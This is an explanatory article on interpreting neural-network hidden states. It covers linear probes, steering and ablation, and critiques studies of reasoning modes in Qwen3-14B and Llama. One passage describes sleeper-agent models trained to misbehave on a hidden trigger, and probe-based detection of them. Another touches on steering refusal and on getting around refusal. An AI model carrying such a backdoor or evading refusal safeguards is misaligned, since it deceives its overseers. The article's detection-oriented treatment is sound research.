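# Hidden-state geometry as evidence for separate processing modes in neural networks, and what linear decodability can show

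## What a claim of separate processing modes says, and how it is tested

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results, each of which is a list of numbers. Researchers can record these lists and treat each one as a point in a space of many dimensions. The points for two kinds of input often fall into separate regions. For instance, a language model's internal states for logic puzzles may lie far from its states for trivia questions. One might infer from this separation that the model processes the two differently, reasoning through the puzzles and looking up answers to the trivia questions.

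A network has separate processing modes if it computes answers by different mechanisms, rather than applying one mechanism to different inputs. Finding that its hidden states for puzzles and trivia questions occupy different positions is not enough to show this. Puzzles and trivia questions are different texts, and different texts put a network into different states regardless of how it then processes them. A claim of separate modes therefore needs other evidence that the mechanisms differ.

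### Hidden states and the tools that measure them

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer in turn computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the position's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so each token position gives 41 points in a 5,120-dimensional space, one before the first layer and one after each layer. Many studies keep only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because that position has access to the whole prompt and the model computes the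 first token of its answer there.

The standard tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a network's hidden states while keeping the network's own weights fixed. For two classes, the probe computes *w·h + b*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state *h* plus a constant, and assigns the class by the sign of the result. The boundary between the two predicted classes is a hyperplane, a flat surface perpendicular to *w*. If the probe also predicts the label on examples outside its training set, the label is linearly decodable.

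The difference-in-means direction is cruder and needs no training. It is the mean hidden state of class A minus that of class B, *v* = mean(*h* | A) − mean(*h* | B), and the dot product *h·v* gives any new hidden state a score. The idea has roots in older work on word vectors. In 2013, researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

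The AUROC measures how well a classifier's scores separate two classes, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, describes a test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. A team led by Monte MacDiarmid took the difference between the mean hidden states for two sets of prompts, one in which the assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers no. Scores along that direction picked out the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompts used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

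Published figures usually reduce hidden states from thousands of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the points vary most, while UMAP, a non-linear method, is designed to keep close neighbours close. The gap between two clusters in a UMAP plot is not a reliable measure of the distance between them in the original space, but the plots can still be very persuasive. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) obtained three cleanly separated UMAP clusters for three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, then traced the separation to the format of the questions.

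The last tool is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points varies locally. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube sits in three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, found a way to estimate it from two distances per point: *r₁* to the nearest neighbour and *r₂* to the second nearest. In a space of many dimensions nearly all the volume around a point lies far out, so the second neighbour is barely more distant than the first. In few dimensions it is often much more distant. If the density of points is roughly constant over that short range, the ratio μ = *r₂/r₁* follows the distribution *f*(μ) = *d* μ^(−*d*−1), where *d* is the intrinsic dimension and the density has cancelled out. The natural logarithm of μ then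 averages 1/*d*, which gives

*d* = 1 / mean(log(*r₂/r₁*)).

Suppose the second neighbour is typically about 5 per cent farther away than the first, so the logarithms of the distance ratios average 0.05 and *d* = 1/0.05 = 20. This calculation uses the maximum-likelihood form of the estimator. *intRinsic* (2021), a paper on statistical software, includes this form with a small-sample correction. Facco and colleagues originally discarded the largest tenth of the ratios and fitted a straight line to the rest. On a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, they got an estimate of 2.01.

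The estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on scale. When the same team added slight noise in 20 more directions to a flat plane, the method estimated 2 dimensions with about 1,000 points. With more points the estimate rose, because neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter. Two classes of prompt can therefore differ in intrinsic dimension because one is more varied or more densely sampled, even if the network treats both the same way.

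### Four claims of rising strength

"The hidden states separate, so the processing differs" runs together four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

1. The hidden states contain the information. Some function, however complicated, recovers the label from them. This asks very little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it. Any label that a reader could work out from the text will pass.
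2. A linear probe can read the information. The evidence is accuracy on held-out examples, set against a suitable baseline.
3. The network's later layers use the information. Here somebody has to change the hidden states and show that the output changes to match.
4. The network runs a different mechanism in the two cases. This takes interventions showing that different parts of the network do the work for the two kinds of input.

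Recent methodological papers make much the same distinctions. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (a feature becomes linearly decodable) from its use (later computation depends on it), and criticise the literature for often conflating the two. They add that even a claim of formation means little unless it specifies the model, the location inside it, the exact definition of the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

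Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If hidden states at a layer predict refusal, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the hidden states changes how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new ways of getting around refusal. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened on a particular prompt if its hidden state had been different, and is harder still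 to answer.

A network can use a difference in hidden state without having a separate mechanism for each state. A pocket calculator passes through different internal states when it adds 2 and 3 than when it adds 20 and 30, and its later stages use that difference to produce the answer, but the same adder handles both sums. Someone who claims two modes has to show that the difference in state selects which procedure runs, rather than only giving a single procedure different inputs.

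### Interventions

Steering is the simplest test of whether a network uses a direction found in its hidden states. While the network runs, researchers add a chosen vector to its hidden states, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and check whether the output changes. The best-known case uses the difference between the mean hidden states for prompts a model refuses and prompts it answers. Barez and colleagues report that steering along this direction strongly changes how often models refuse. But a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network, so careful studies also steer with random vectors of the same size. The survey also warns that steering may change several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

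The test also depends on what counts as the output. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) steered the hidden states of words from one grammatical form to another, such as from past tense to the "-ing" form, and found large effects across most of the models they tried. They measured success by whether a classifier they had trained changed its prediction on the altered hidden state. This shows that the steering direction matches what the classifier detects, but not whether the model would have written anything different.

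In ablation, researchers delete a component or a direction and see what the network can no longer do. To remove a probe's direction *w*, they replace each hidden state *h* with *h* − (*h·w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*, which subtracts its component along *w*. If performance drops, the deleted information probably contributed, though the deletion may also have removed something else. If performance doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, as Barez and colleagues note, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or have another way to reach the answer.

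In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and replace a hidden state in the second run with the corresponding one from the first. They then check whether the second run's output moves towards the first's. They can also swap only the part of the hidden state along a probe's direction. Patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether the network needs it. The result can depend on which layer and token position the researchers choose.

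The classic standard of evidence for separate mechanisms is the double dissociation, which comes from neuropsychology. One patient may lose the ability to produce speech but still understand it, while another shows the reverse. In a neural network, a double dissociation takes two interventions, each of which damages a different ability and spares the other. One such result is not enough to show separate mechanisms. If deleting some attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) ruins a model's reasoning but leaves its recall intact, reasoning may simply be the harder task and so the first to suffer from any damage. A second deletion that ruins recall and spares reasoning rules out that explanation, because if reasoning were always the first to suffer, the second deletion would have harmed it too.

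### Why separation is cheap

Interventions take a lot of work, and many papers rely mainly on showing that hidden states separate. In a space with thousands of dimensions, separation alone is very weak evidence for separate processing modes.

A straight line can separate any red and blue colouring of three points on a sheet of paper, provided the points do not all lie on one line. With four points, at least one colouring cannot be separated this way. More generally, a hyperplane in *d* dimensions can split any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points if they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). This is because a hyperplane has *d* + 1 free numbers, made up of *d* weights *w* and an offset *b*. Requiring *w·h + b* to equal +1 for every point *h* in one class and −1 for every point in the other gives one linear equation per point. With no more than *d* + 1 points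 in general position, these equations have a solution for every possible set of labels.

Sahoo and colleagues used 750 prompts. Fitting a hyperplane to them in Qwen3-14B means solving 750 equations in 5,121 unknowns, so a hyperplane could have separated the two groups perfectly even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. Such random labels almost always remain separable until the number of prompts approaches twice the number of unknowns, a little over 10,000.

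With so many spare unknowns, many hyperplanes fit the same data, and the training method determines which one the probe learns. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines probes that predict a quantity. Without regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, these probes can decode well but settle on directions that fail when researchers intervene along them. When researchers used interventions to choose the strength of the penalty, the probes were largely faithful and pointed in directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. So even a real and accurate readout may not point along the direction the network uses.

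The usual remedy for the counting problem is to test the probe on held-out data. In five-fold cross-validation on 750 prompts, researchers train the probe on 600, test it on the other 150, and rotate until every prompt has been used for testing. A probe trained on random labels scores at chance on the test prompts, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over. Sahoo and colleagues got 100 per cent on held-out prompts, which dimension counting cannot explain, so the hidden states do contain a pattern related to the labels.

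A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself from simpler information in the hidden states, rather than by reading out an answer already encoded there. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The hidden states should not encode these arbitrary tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Memorising also works on held-out data because the same words recur in the test sentences. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

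On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored about the same on the real tags, at 97.3 per cent, but it also reached 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one of the main arguments for linear probes, although 71.2 per cent on arbitrary labels is still substantial. The same check can change how results from newer models are interpreted, as Li and Subramani found when they ran it on 25 of them, up to Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes identified a word's dictionary form with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but selectivity was close to zero. For grammatical features such as tense and number, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6.

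Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may not resemble natural language closely enough to be a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probe is applied to a network with random weights. The control score therefore reflects the representation as well as the probe. A more important limit for work on processing modes is that control tasks suit properties of words, and it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences, as Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. Entire prompts rarely repeat, so if each one is given a random label, memorising the training labels does not help on the test set and the control score is at chance.

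Neither safeguard rules out a confound, a property that varies together with the label. Suppose every reasoning question in a study comes from a dataset with four answer options, and every recall question from a dataset with two. A probe that detects the number of options will classify every prompt correctly, including held-out prompts, because those come from the same two datasets. It will also look highly selective, because randomising the labels breaks their link with the number of options as thoroughly as their link with reasoning. The study by Sahoo and colleagues had such a confound because it deliberately copied the common practice of drawing each kind of reasoning from its own dataset. A probe for the dataset was exactly as accurate as a probe for the reasoning.

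Interventions can have the same problem. If only the reasoning questions have answer options, deleting a component that parses those options will hurt performance on the reasoning questions but not on the recall questions, so the component will look like a reasoning component. It is better to use prompts that match on the surface but differ in what they demand, or a second test set in which the surface feature does not track the label. If neither is possible, researchers can try to remove the surface information from the hidden states by regression, but this is difficult when the surface feature and the label coincide.

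### What the geometry is good for

The inference has a reasonable basis, because every layer writes its output into the residual stream. If a network used different components for deduction and recall, those components would write different vectors, and the hidden states should reflect the difference. The measurement also doesn't require knowing which components do what, which is hard to determine in a large model. It takes one forward pass per prompt and a classifier that trains in seconds.

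Linear structure also seems to matter to the network, not only to the observer. Attention and the other parts of a transformer layer begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix of weights, so the next layer can directly use information that a linear map can extract. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory that derives the success of linear readouts from constraints in the architecture. Some experiments support this view. In one from 2018, described by Belinkov, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects, so in that case the probe had found something the model used. In other experiments, removing decodable information made little difference.

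Separate processing modes would produce distinguishable hidden states, but so would different texts processed by a single mechanism. If separation is almost certain either way, finding it is very weak evidence for separate modes. Failing to find it would be more informative, because separate modes are less plausible if they produce no detectable difference in hidden states, although a linear probe can also miss a non-linear difference. Separation is stronger evidence when the text stays the same and the processing varies, or when the separation predicts something about behaviour that the text alone does not.

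Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes for generating hypotheses, comparing layers and auditing models for sensitive information, but reject them as evidence of causal relevance or mechanism. The sleeper-agent detector meets this standard because a safety filter only has to flag a problem. They also recommend that probing studies include control-task baselines, the simplest adequate probe, causal tests, and results across several seeds and data splits. This advice is sound, but they go too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property, because a probe that had learned to count answer options would also be highly selective.

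## Deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided reasoning into three kinds, of which only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. If all the balls in a bag are white and these balls came from the bag, then these balls are white. Induction goes from cases to a rule. If these balls came from the bag and are white, then all the balls in the bag are probably white. Abduction goes from a rule and a result to a possible explanation. If all the balls in the bag are white and these balls are white, then perhaps they came from the bag.

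A language model might have separate mechanisms for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, or it might handle all three in the same way. Sahoo and colleagues point out that if there is one general mechanism, training on one kind of reasoning may carry over to the others, and improving that mechanism may be the way to repair a weakness in one kind. They are right that the clean separation they found in Qwen3-14B is not evidence of separate modes. But their further conclusion, that the model reasons in largely the same way throughout, does not follow from their tests.

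### Perfect separation at layer 32

The study used 250 questions from each of three public benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. LogiQA 2.0 contains logic questions about short passages, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions, both with four answer options. Each αNLI question gives two observations and two hypotheses, and the model must choose the hypothesis that better explains the observations. Each question's label came from its dataset, so every ARC question counted as inductive, whatever kind of reasoning the model used to answer it.

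Sahoo and colleagues put all 750 questions into the same prompt template, which told the model to think step by step and then give a letter. They switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes a long, separate chain of reasoning before it answers. The model answered 73.2 per cent of the LogiQA questions correctly, 93.6 per cent of ARC and 91.2 per cent of αNLI. Sahoo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last input token's hidden states at each of 41 points, from before the first layer to after the last.

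At layer 32, where the probe classified every held-out question correctly, the hidden states for the three reasoning types also formed largely separate clouds. Among correctly answered questions, the estimated intrinsic dimension was 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction. By a nearest-neighbour measure of overlap, fewer than 1.5 per cent of points lay inside another type's region. For every pair of types, the mean hidden states were farther apart than the average radius of the two clouds.

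Probe accuracy climbs from near chance to 100 per cent across the layers as information about the question reaches the last position. Every prompt ends with the same template tokens, so before the first layer the hidden state at that position is the model's stored vector for the final token. This vector is identical for all 750 prompts, so no probe can do better than guess. Attention then brings in information from earlier positions, layer by layer. A probe for the question's topic or its number of answers would probably show a similar rise, so the rise does not by itself show that the model gradually settles into one of three modes.

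Using hidden states from the last input token also limits the study, because at that point the model has read the question but has not yet written any of its reasoning. If it works differently on deductive and abductive problems, much of the difference might appear only while it writes out the steps, and these hidden states would not show it.

### Four tests for format

Sahoo and colleagues ran four tests to find out whether the probe was reading the format of the questions.

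In the first, a probe for the source dataset matched the reasoning probe's perfect score. This had to happen because the reasoning label and the dataset agree on every example, so no classifier trained on these examples can show which of the two it has learned.

The paper next reports that a classifier given only the number of answer options identified the reasoning type 33.3 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. If the data are as described, this figure must be wrong. The 250 abductive questions all have two options and the other 500 have four, so the classifier should get every abductive question right. It should also get 250 of the others right by labelling them all deductive or all inductive, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7 per cent. The paper concludes that option count "partially separates" the types, which is true, but a score of 33.3 per cent would show no separation.

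The third test excluded αNLI and compared only the two datasets with four options. The probe's accuracy remained nearly perfect, so it does not depend on option count alone. The paper attributes the remaining separation to differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject matter. LogiQA passages and science questions certainly differ in these ways, but they would do so whether or not the model used separate mechanisms for deduction and induction. A classifier trained only on the words of the prompts would have shown how accurately vocabulary alone can separate the datasets.

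They call the fourth test the key result. They fitted a regression to predict each hidden state from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They then trained new probes on the residuals, the part of each hidden state that the regression did not predict. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 33.5 per cent. They concluded that the separation was "entirely format-driven" and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

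### Why the regression had to give chance accuracy

The problem is that the regression includes the source dataset, which in this study matches the reasoning label exactly. The best prediction of a hidden state from its dataset alone is that dataset's mean hidden state, so subtracting the prediction gives all three reasoning types the same mean, regardless of why their means differed.

Two imaginary networks, A and B, each have a hidden state of only two numbers. In both, the first number is the count of answer options. In A, the second number is the output of a circuit that runs only during deduction, plus noise. B has no such circuit, so its second number is only noise. Each network gets two deductive and two abductive prompts.

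| | Network A (deduction circuit) | Network B (no deduction circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive hidden states | (4, 9) and (4, 11) | (4, −1) and (4, 1) |
| Abductive hidden states | (2, −1) and (2, 1) | (2, −1) and (2, 1) |
| Deductive mean | (4, 10) | (4, 0) |
| Abductive mean | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Deductive residuals | (0, −1) and (0, 1) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) |
| Abductive residuals | (0, −1) and (0, 1) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) |

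Network A has a separate mechanism for deduction and network B does not, but their residuals are identical. In both networks the deductive residuals also match the abductive ones, so a probe trained to separate them performs at chance. In network A, the regression has removed the mechanism's contribution along with the effect of option count.

A theorem shows that this is not a quirk of the example. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for erasing a concept from a network's hidden states, and proved that two conditions are equivalent:

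1. Every class has the same mean hidden state.
2. No linear predictor *Wh + b* achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.

Linear probes are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is a convex loss. If all the class means are equal, a linear predictor cannot achieve a lower convex loss than a constant predictor that ignores *h*. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output for the class mean, *W* · mean(*h* | class) + *b*, so equal means give every class the same average output. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss is never lower than the loss at the average output, so always predicting that output does at least as well. If the means differ, giving a constant predictor a small weight along the difference between them lowers its cross-entropy loss.

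The same work proved that the residuals from regressing the hidden states on the label, shifted by a constant, are the closest vectors to the originals that have zero covariance with the label. So when Sahoo and colleagues found that a linear probe could not recover the label, they had already in effect applied an optimal method for erasing it.

The theorem does not entirely rule out above-chance accuracy, because it concerns expected loss. If a probe gives one class the scores 1, 1, 1 and −3 and another class the scores −1, −1, −1 and 3, both means are zero, but a cut-off at zero classifies six of the eight correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which also measures something other than convex loss. But a probe trained on cross-entropy would not find that cut-off, because its best weight on the score is zero. In the Qwen3 study, the class means are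 also only approximately equal within each training fold, and the study's penalised (ridge) regression removes slightly less than the full difference. Accuracy close to chance is still the expected result whether or not the model has reasoning modes.

Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations. They call the residual analysis "conservative" because a regression that includes the dataset may remove genuine signal along with format. This understates the problem, because the analysis would miss a difference in means of any size, not just a weak one. They also recommend residual analysis as a standard control for other studies. If those studies draw each class from its own dataset and include the dataset in the regression, they will get chance accuracy for the same reason.

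The paper suggests a gentler version for future work, which would remove only option count and response length. That would not settle the question either, because the probe already separates LogiQA and ARC questions, which have the same number of options. Some separation would probably remain, and it could still come from vocabulary or from reasoning. Removing response length could also remove evidence for the reasoning mode, since length is partly an effect of the mode if deduction takes the model more steps than abduction.

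The regression also cannot explain the differences in intrinsic dimension, although the paper attributes all of the geometry to format. Subtracting a mean from a set of points doesn't change the distances between them, and the estimator uses only those distances. The regression would therefore leave the estimates of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6 unchanged, apart from a small adjustment for response length. The differences may well reflect how varied the questions in each dataset are, but the study did not test this.

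### The model's written reasoning

Two further tests did not depend on the regression. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with a short description of each reasoning type. The deductive description, for example, mentions syllogisms and strict logical steps, while the abductive one mentions competing hypotheses and ruling out alternatives. They used the model's last-layer hidden states to turn the descriptions and the reasoning into vectors, then assigned each piece of reasoning to the description with the highest cosine similarity. The assigned type matched the dataset's label 42.5 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance. They call this only marginally above chance and conclude that the model uses "a largely uniform strategy".

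But 42.5 per cent is statistically far above chance, so the written reasoning does vary with the dataset. If all 750 questions count, guessing would give 250 matches with a standard error of about 13, and the model's reasoning gave about 319, more than five standard errors higher. If only the 645 correctly answered questions count, the gap is still nearly five standard errors.

This is not evidence for separate modes, because reasoning about a logic passage will repeat words from that passage, and some of them may resemble the deductive description. The study also never checked whether the method could recognise reasoning of a known type, so agreement might be low because the method is crude, and the low agreement is not evidence against separate modes. The labels are doubtful too. A science question often needs a remembered fact and a simple application of it, and a model that answers an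 ARC question this way would count as a mismatch even if it has an inductive mode.

### Steering with 15 questions

The last test used steering to check whether the difference between the class means affects what the model does. Sahoo and colleagues took questions the model had got wrong and added a vector to the hidden state at layer 32. The vector pointed from the mean hidden state of the reasoning type most common among wrong answers towards that of the type most common among right answers. They mainly measured how many wrong answers became right. As a control, they repeated this with 20 random vectors of the same length.

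Steering along the chosen direction corrected 40.0 per cent of the wrong answers, and steering along the 20 random directions corrected 31.7 per cent on average. Some corrections from random directions are expected, because disturbing the model gives it something like a second attempt at a multiple-choice question. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The paper presents this as confirmation that the geometry has no functional link to reasoning.

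The test used at most 15 questions. On 15 questions, the chosen direction's 40.0 per cent is six corrections, compared with an average of 4.75 for the random directions. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen direction had to beat all of them to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. By a rough calculation that treats the questions as independent, a direction that truly corrected half of all wrong answers would pass about 30 per cent of the time, and one that corrected 60 per cent, nearly twice the random rate, would pass only a little more than half the time. The result is therefore compatible with both no effect and quite a large one.

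It is also unclear why switching modes should correct an answer, since a model pushed from deduction into abduction on a deductive problem might do worse. A more relevant measure is the proportion of answers whose reasoning type changed, but the paper describes it only as "comparable" for chosen and random directions. In another experiment, the researchers added two steering vectors at once, each towards a different reasoning type. The output became incoherent every time, for both chosen and random pairs, so steering this strong cannot show whether the direction matters.

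*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used random-direction controls in a larger study of the same model, Qwen3-14B. It steered the model along a direction meant to make it less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and compared the effect with those of 320 random directions on 128 test items. The chosen direction had a mean effect of 4.23 on the study's scale. None of the random directions matched it, and 95 per cent had effects below 2.35. The study had started with 100 random directions, which were too few to reach its stricter significance threshold.

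Luo and colleagues also showed how little a random-direction control rules out. In 5,120 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a cosine whose standard deviation is about 1/√5120, or 0.014. Outperforming random vectors therefore shows that a steering vector does something an arbitrary push would not, but the effect may still come from a related concept rather than the intended one. For a harder comparison, they rebuilt their steering vector after randomly swapping which example in each contrasting pair counted as sycophantic. Four of 320 such vectors had a larger effect than the original, enough for the original to fail the test. All four had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the original, so they still contained much of its direction. Luo and colleagues warn that failing such a test is not evidence that there is no effect.

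Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted their vectors so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, whereas the reasoning study matched only length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used both controls. Across 109 steering settings, the learned directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length. They also shifted behaviour more than vectors matched for disruption. Each comparison used 20 sampled directions, as in the reasoning study, but pooling 109 settings makes up for much of the small sample size.

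None of the tests on Qwen3-14B can distinguish a model with three reasoning modes from a model with one mode and three formats of question, so the perfect probe score is not evidence for separate modes. Sahoo and colleagues also have a good reason to think that the probe was identifying which dataset each question came from. If some ARC questions do not require induction, a probe that detected the true mode should sometimes disagree with the labels, and this one never did. But a probe could identify the dataset whether or not the model has separate modes, so it is still an open question whether Qwen3-14B has them.

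### "Phases" of reasoning in law, science, code and mathematics

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) draws much bolder conclusions from the same kind of design. It compares the final-layer hidden states of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on four subjects. In the larger model, the hidden states for legal reasoning spread over fewer dimensions, so the paper says that legal reasoning "crystallises". Those for science and mathematics changed little, and the paper calls them "liquid". Code formed separate clusters, which the paper calls a "lattice" and interprets as distinct problem-solving strategies.

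Each subject had one dataset with its own task: sorting Supreme Court opinions into 14 issue areas for law, solving school word problems for mathematics, answering graduate-level questions for science, and completing Python functions for code. Anderson used the same extraction procedure throughout but did not match the tasks for format, difficulty or number of examples, and acknowledges that the geometric differences may partly reflect the data. The two models differ in release (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) as well as size.

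Code may look compact largely because its dataset is small. The main measure is the number of principal components needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance, and *n* points can never need more than *n* − 1 components. The code dataset has 164 problems, so its score could not exceed 163, and it scored 92 to 115. The science dataset, with 500 questions, scored 235 to 237, and the mathematics dataset, with 7,473 problems, scored 501.

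The figure of 501 is suspicious because it appears for mathematics in both models and for law in the smaller one, although the datasets differ and the hidden states have 4,096 numbers in one model and 8,192 in the other. The ratio of this figure to the dimension within a single response is also 9.82 in all three cases. Independent measurements are unlikely to agree so exactly, so a limit in the computation is a more likely explanation. If so, the unchanged score for mathematics is uninformative, and the 45 per cent fall for law, from 501 to 274, is measured from an unreliable number.

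As in the Qwen3 study, the clusters and the overall dimension describe hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has begun to write its reasoning. The five clusters of code prompts may therefore be five kinds of programming problem rather than five strategies for solving them.

Anderson measured movement during the written reasoning and found that successive steps between hidden states had an average cosine of about −0.4 in every subject and both models. Anderson interprets this as a universal oscillation caused by opposing effects of attention and the other parts of each layer. A simpler explanation gives nearly the same number. If successive hidden states were independent random points with variance σ², each step between them would have variance 2σ². Consecutive steps would have covariance −σ², because they share a point with opposite signs, so the expected cosine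 would be about −0.5. A value of −0.4 would result if each hidden state depended mostly on the current token and only a little on the one before.

### Separating reasoning from format

A better design would use one format and one vocabulary for every type of reasoning, as Sahoo and colleagues themselves recommend. They also suggest comparing different kinds of question within LogiQA. Having data on all three types is not enough if each type has its own task. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) uses abstract symbolic problems throughout, but deduction means finding values that satisfy a logical formula, induction means continuing a number sequence, and abduction means working backwards from a goal. A probe could separate them by detecting numbers. *Beyond 'Aha!'* (2025) describes all three types in a common scheme of hypotheses, rules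 and observations, but also gives each its own task. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) comes closer, since it generates inductive and abductive questions within a single framework.

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable set of deduction and abduction problems, with 216 of each type built from the same 27 sets of terms and the same eight patterns of premises. Only the kind of inference changes between matching problems. For example, given the premises "All things that were in the bag are white" and "These balls are white", the model should answer that neither proposed conclusion holds when asked what follows, and that the balls were in the bag when asked for the best explanation. The same sentences could also be rearranged into induction problems, with the rule as the conclusion.

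Abe and colleagues tested the models' answers but not their hidden states. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B got 84.7 per cent of the deductive problems right and 75.5 per cent of the abductive ones, while GPT-4 got 95.8 and 28.7 per cent. A study of hidden states would have to allow for this gap, because a probe might detect how hard a problem is for the model rather than how the model solves it. The probe might also detect differences in the instructions, since one task asks for a conclusion and the other for an explanation. Researchers could word each instruction in many ways and test the probe on wordings that were not in its training data, or cross the type of reasoning with the surface features so that neither predicts the other.

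If the hidden states still separated under those conditions, researchers would have reason to look for separate mechanisms, which they would need interventions to find. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such interventions. It identifies attention heads that contribute to multi-step deduction and reports that removing them damaged performance much more than removing random heads. This is better evidence about mechanism than any probe score, but it is at most half of a double dissociation between deduction and the other two kinds of reasoning. Removing the heads also damaged performance on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, so they may not be specific to deduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, lists as future work the question of whether abduction has its own mechanisms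 or reuses those that perform deduction and induction.

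## Reasoning and factual recall along a single direction

A language model may have two ways of answering the same question. Given a well-known arithmetic puzzle, it could work through the steps or repeat an answer it saw in training. If these two ways use different mechanisms, the model's hidden states might show which one it is using.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that separates reasoning questions from recall questions in several language models. They raised the models' accuracy by steering along it, and conclude that it switches a model between a reasoning mode and a memorisation mode. Their evidence covers more models and more varied text than the study of Qwen3-14B. But their definition of a reasoning question depends partly on whether it contains numbers, and they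 did not compare their steering with steering along random directions.

### One direction in eight models

Hong and colleagues computed the direction, *r*, as a difference in means. At each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of every question and subtracted the mean for recall questions from the mean for reasoning questions.

A simple reasoning question asks for the value of (5 + 2) × 3, and a simple recall question asks for the capital of the United States. The real questions came from six sets, three of each kind:

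| Reasoning | Recall |
|---|---|
| GSM8K: school word problems in mathematics | PopQA: short factual questions |
| MGSM: similar problems in ten other languages | C-Eval: humanities questions from Chinese exams |
| MMLU-Pro questions with high reasoning scores | MMLU-Pro questions with low reasoning scores |

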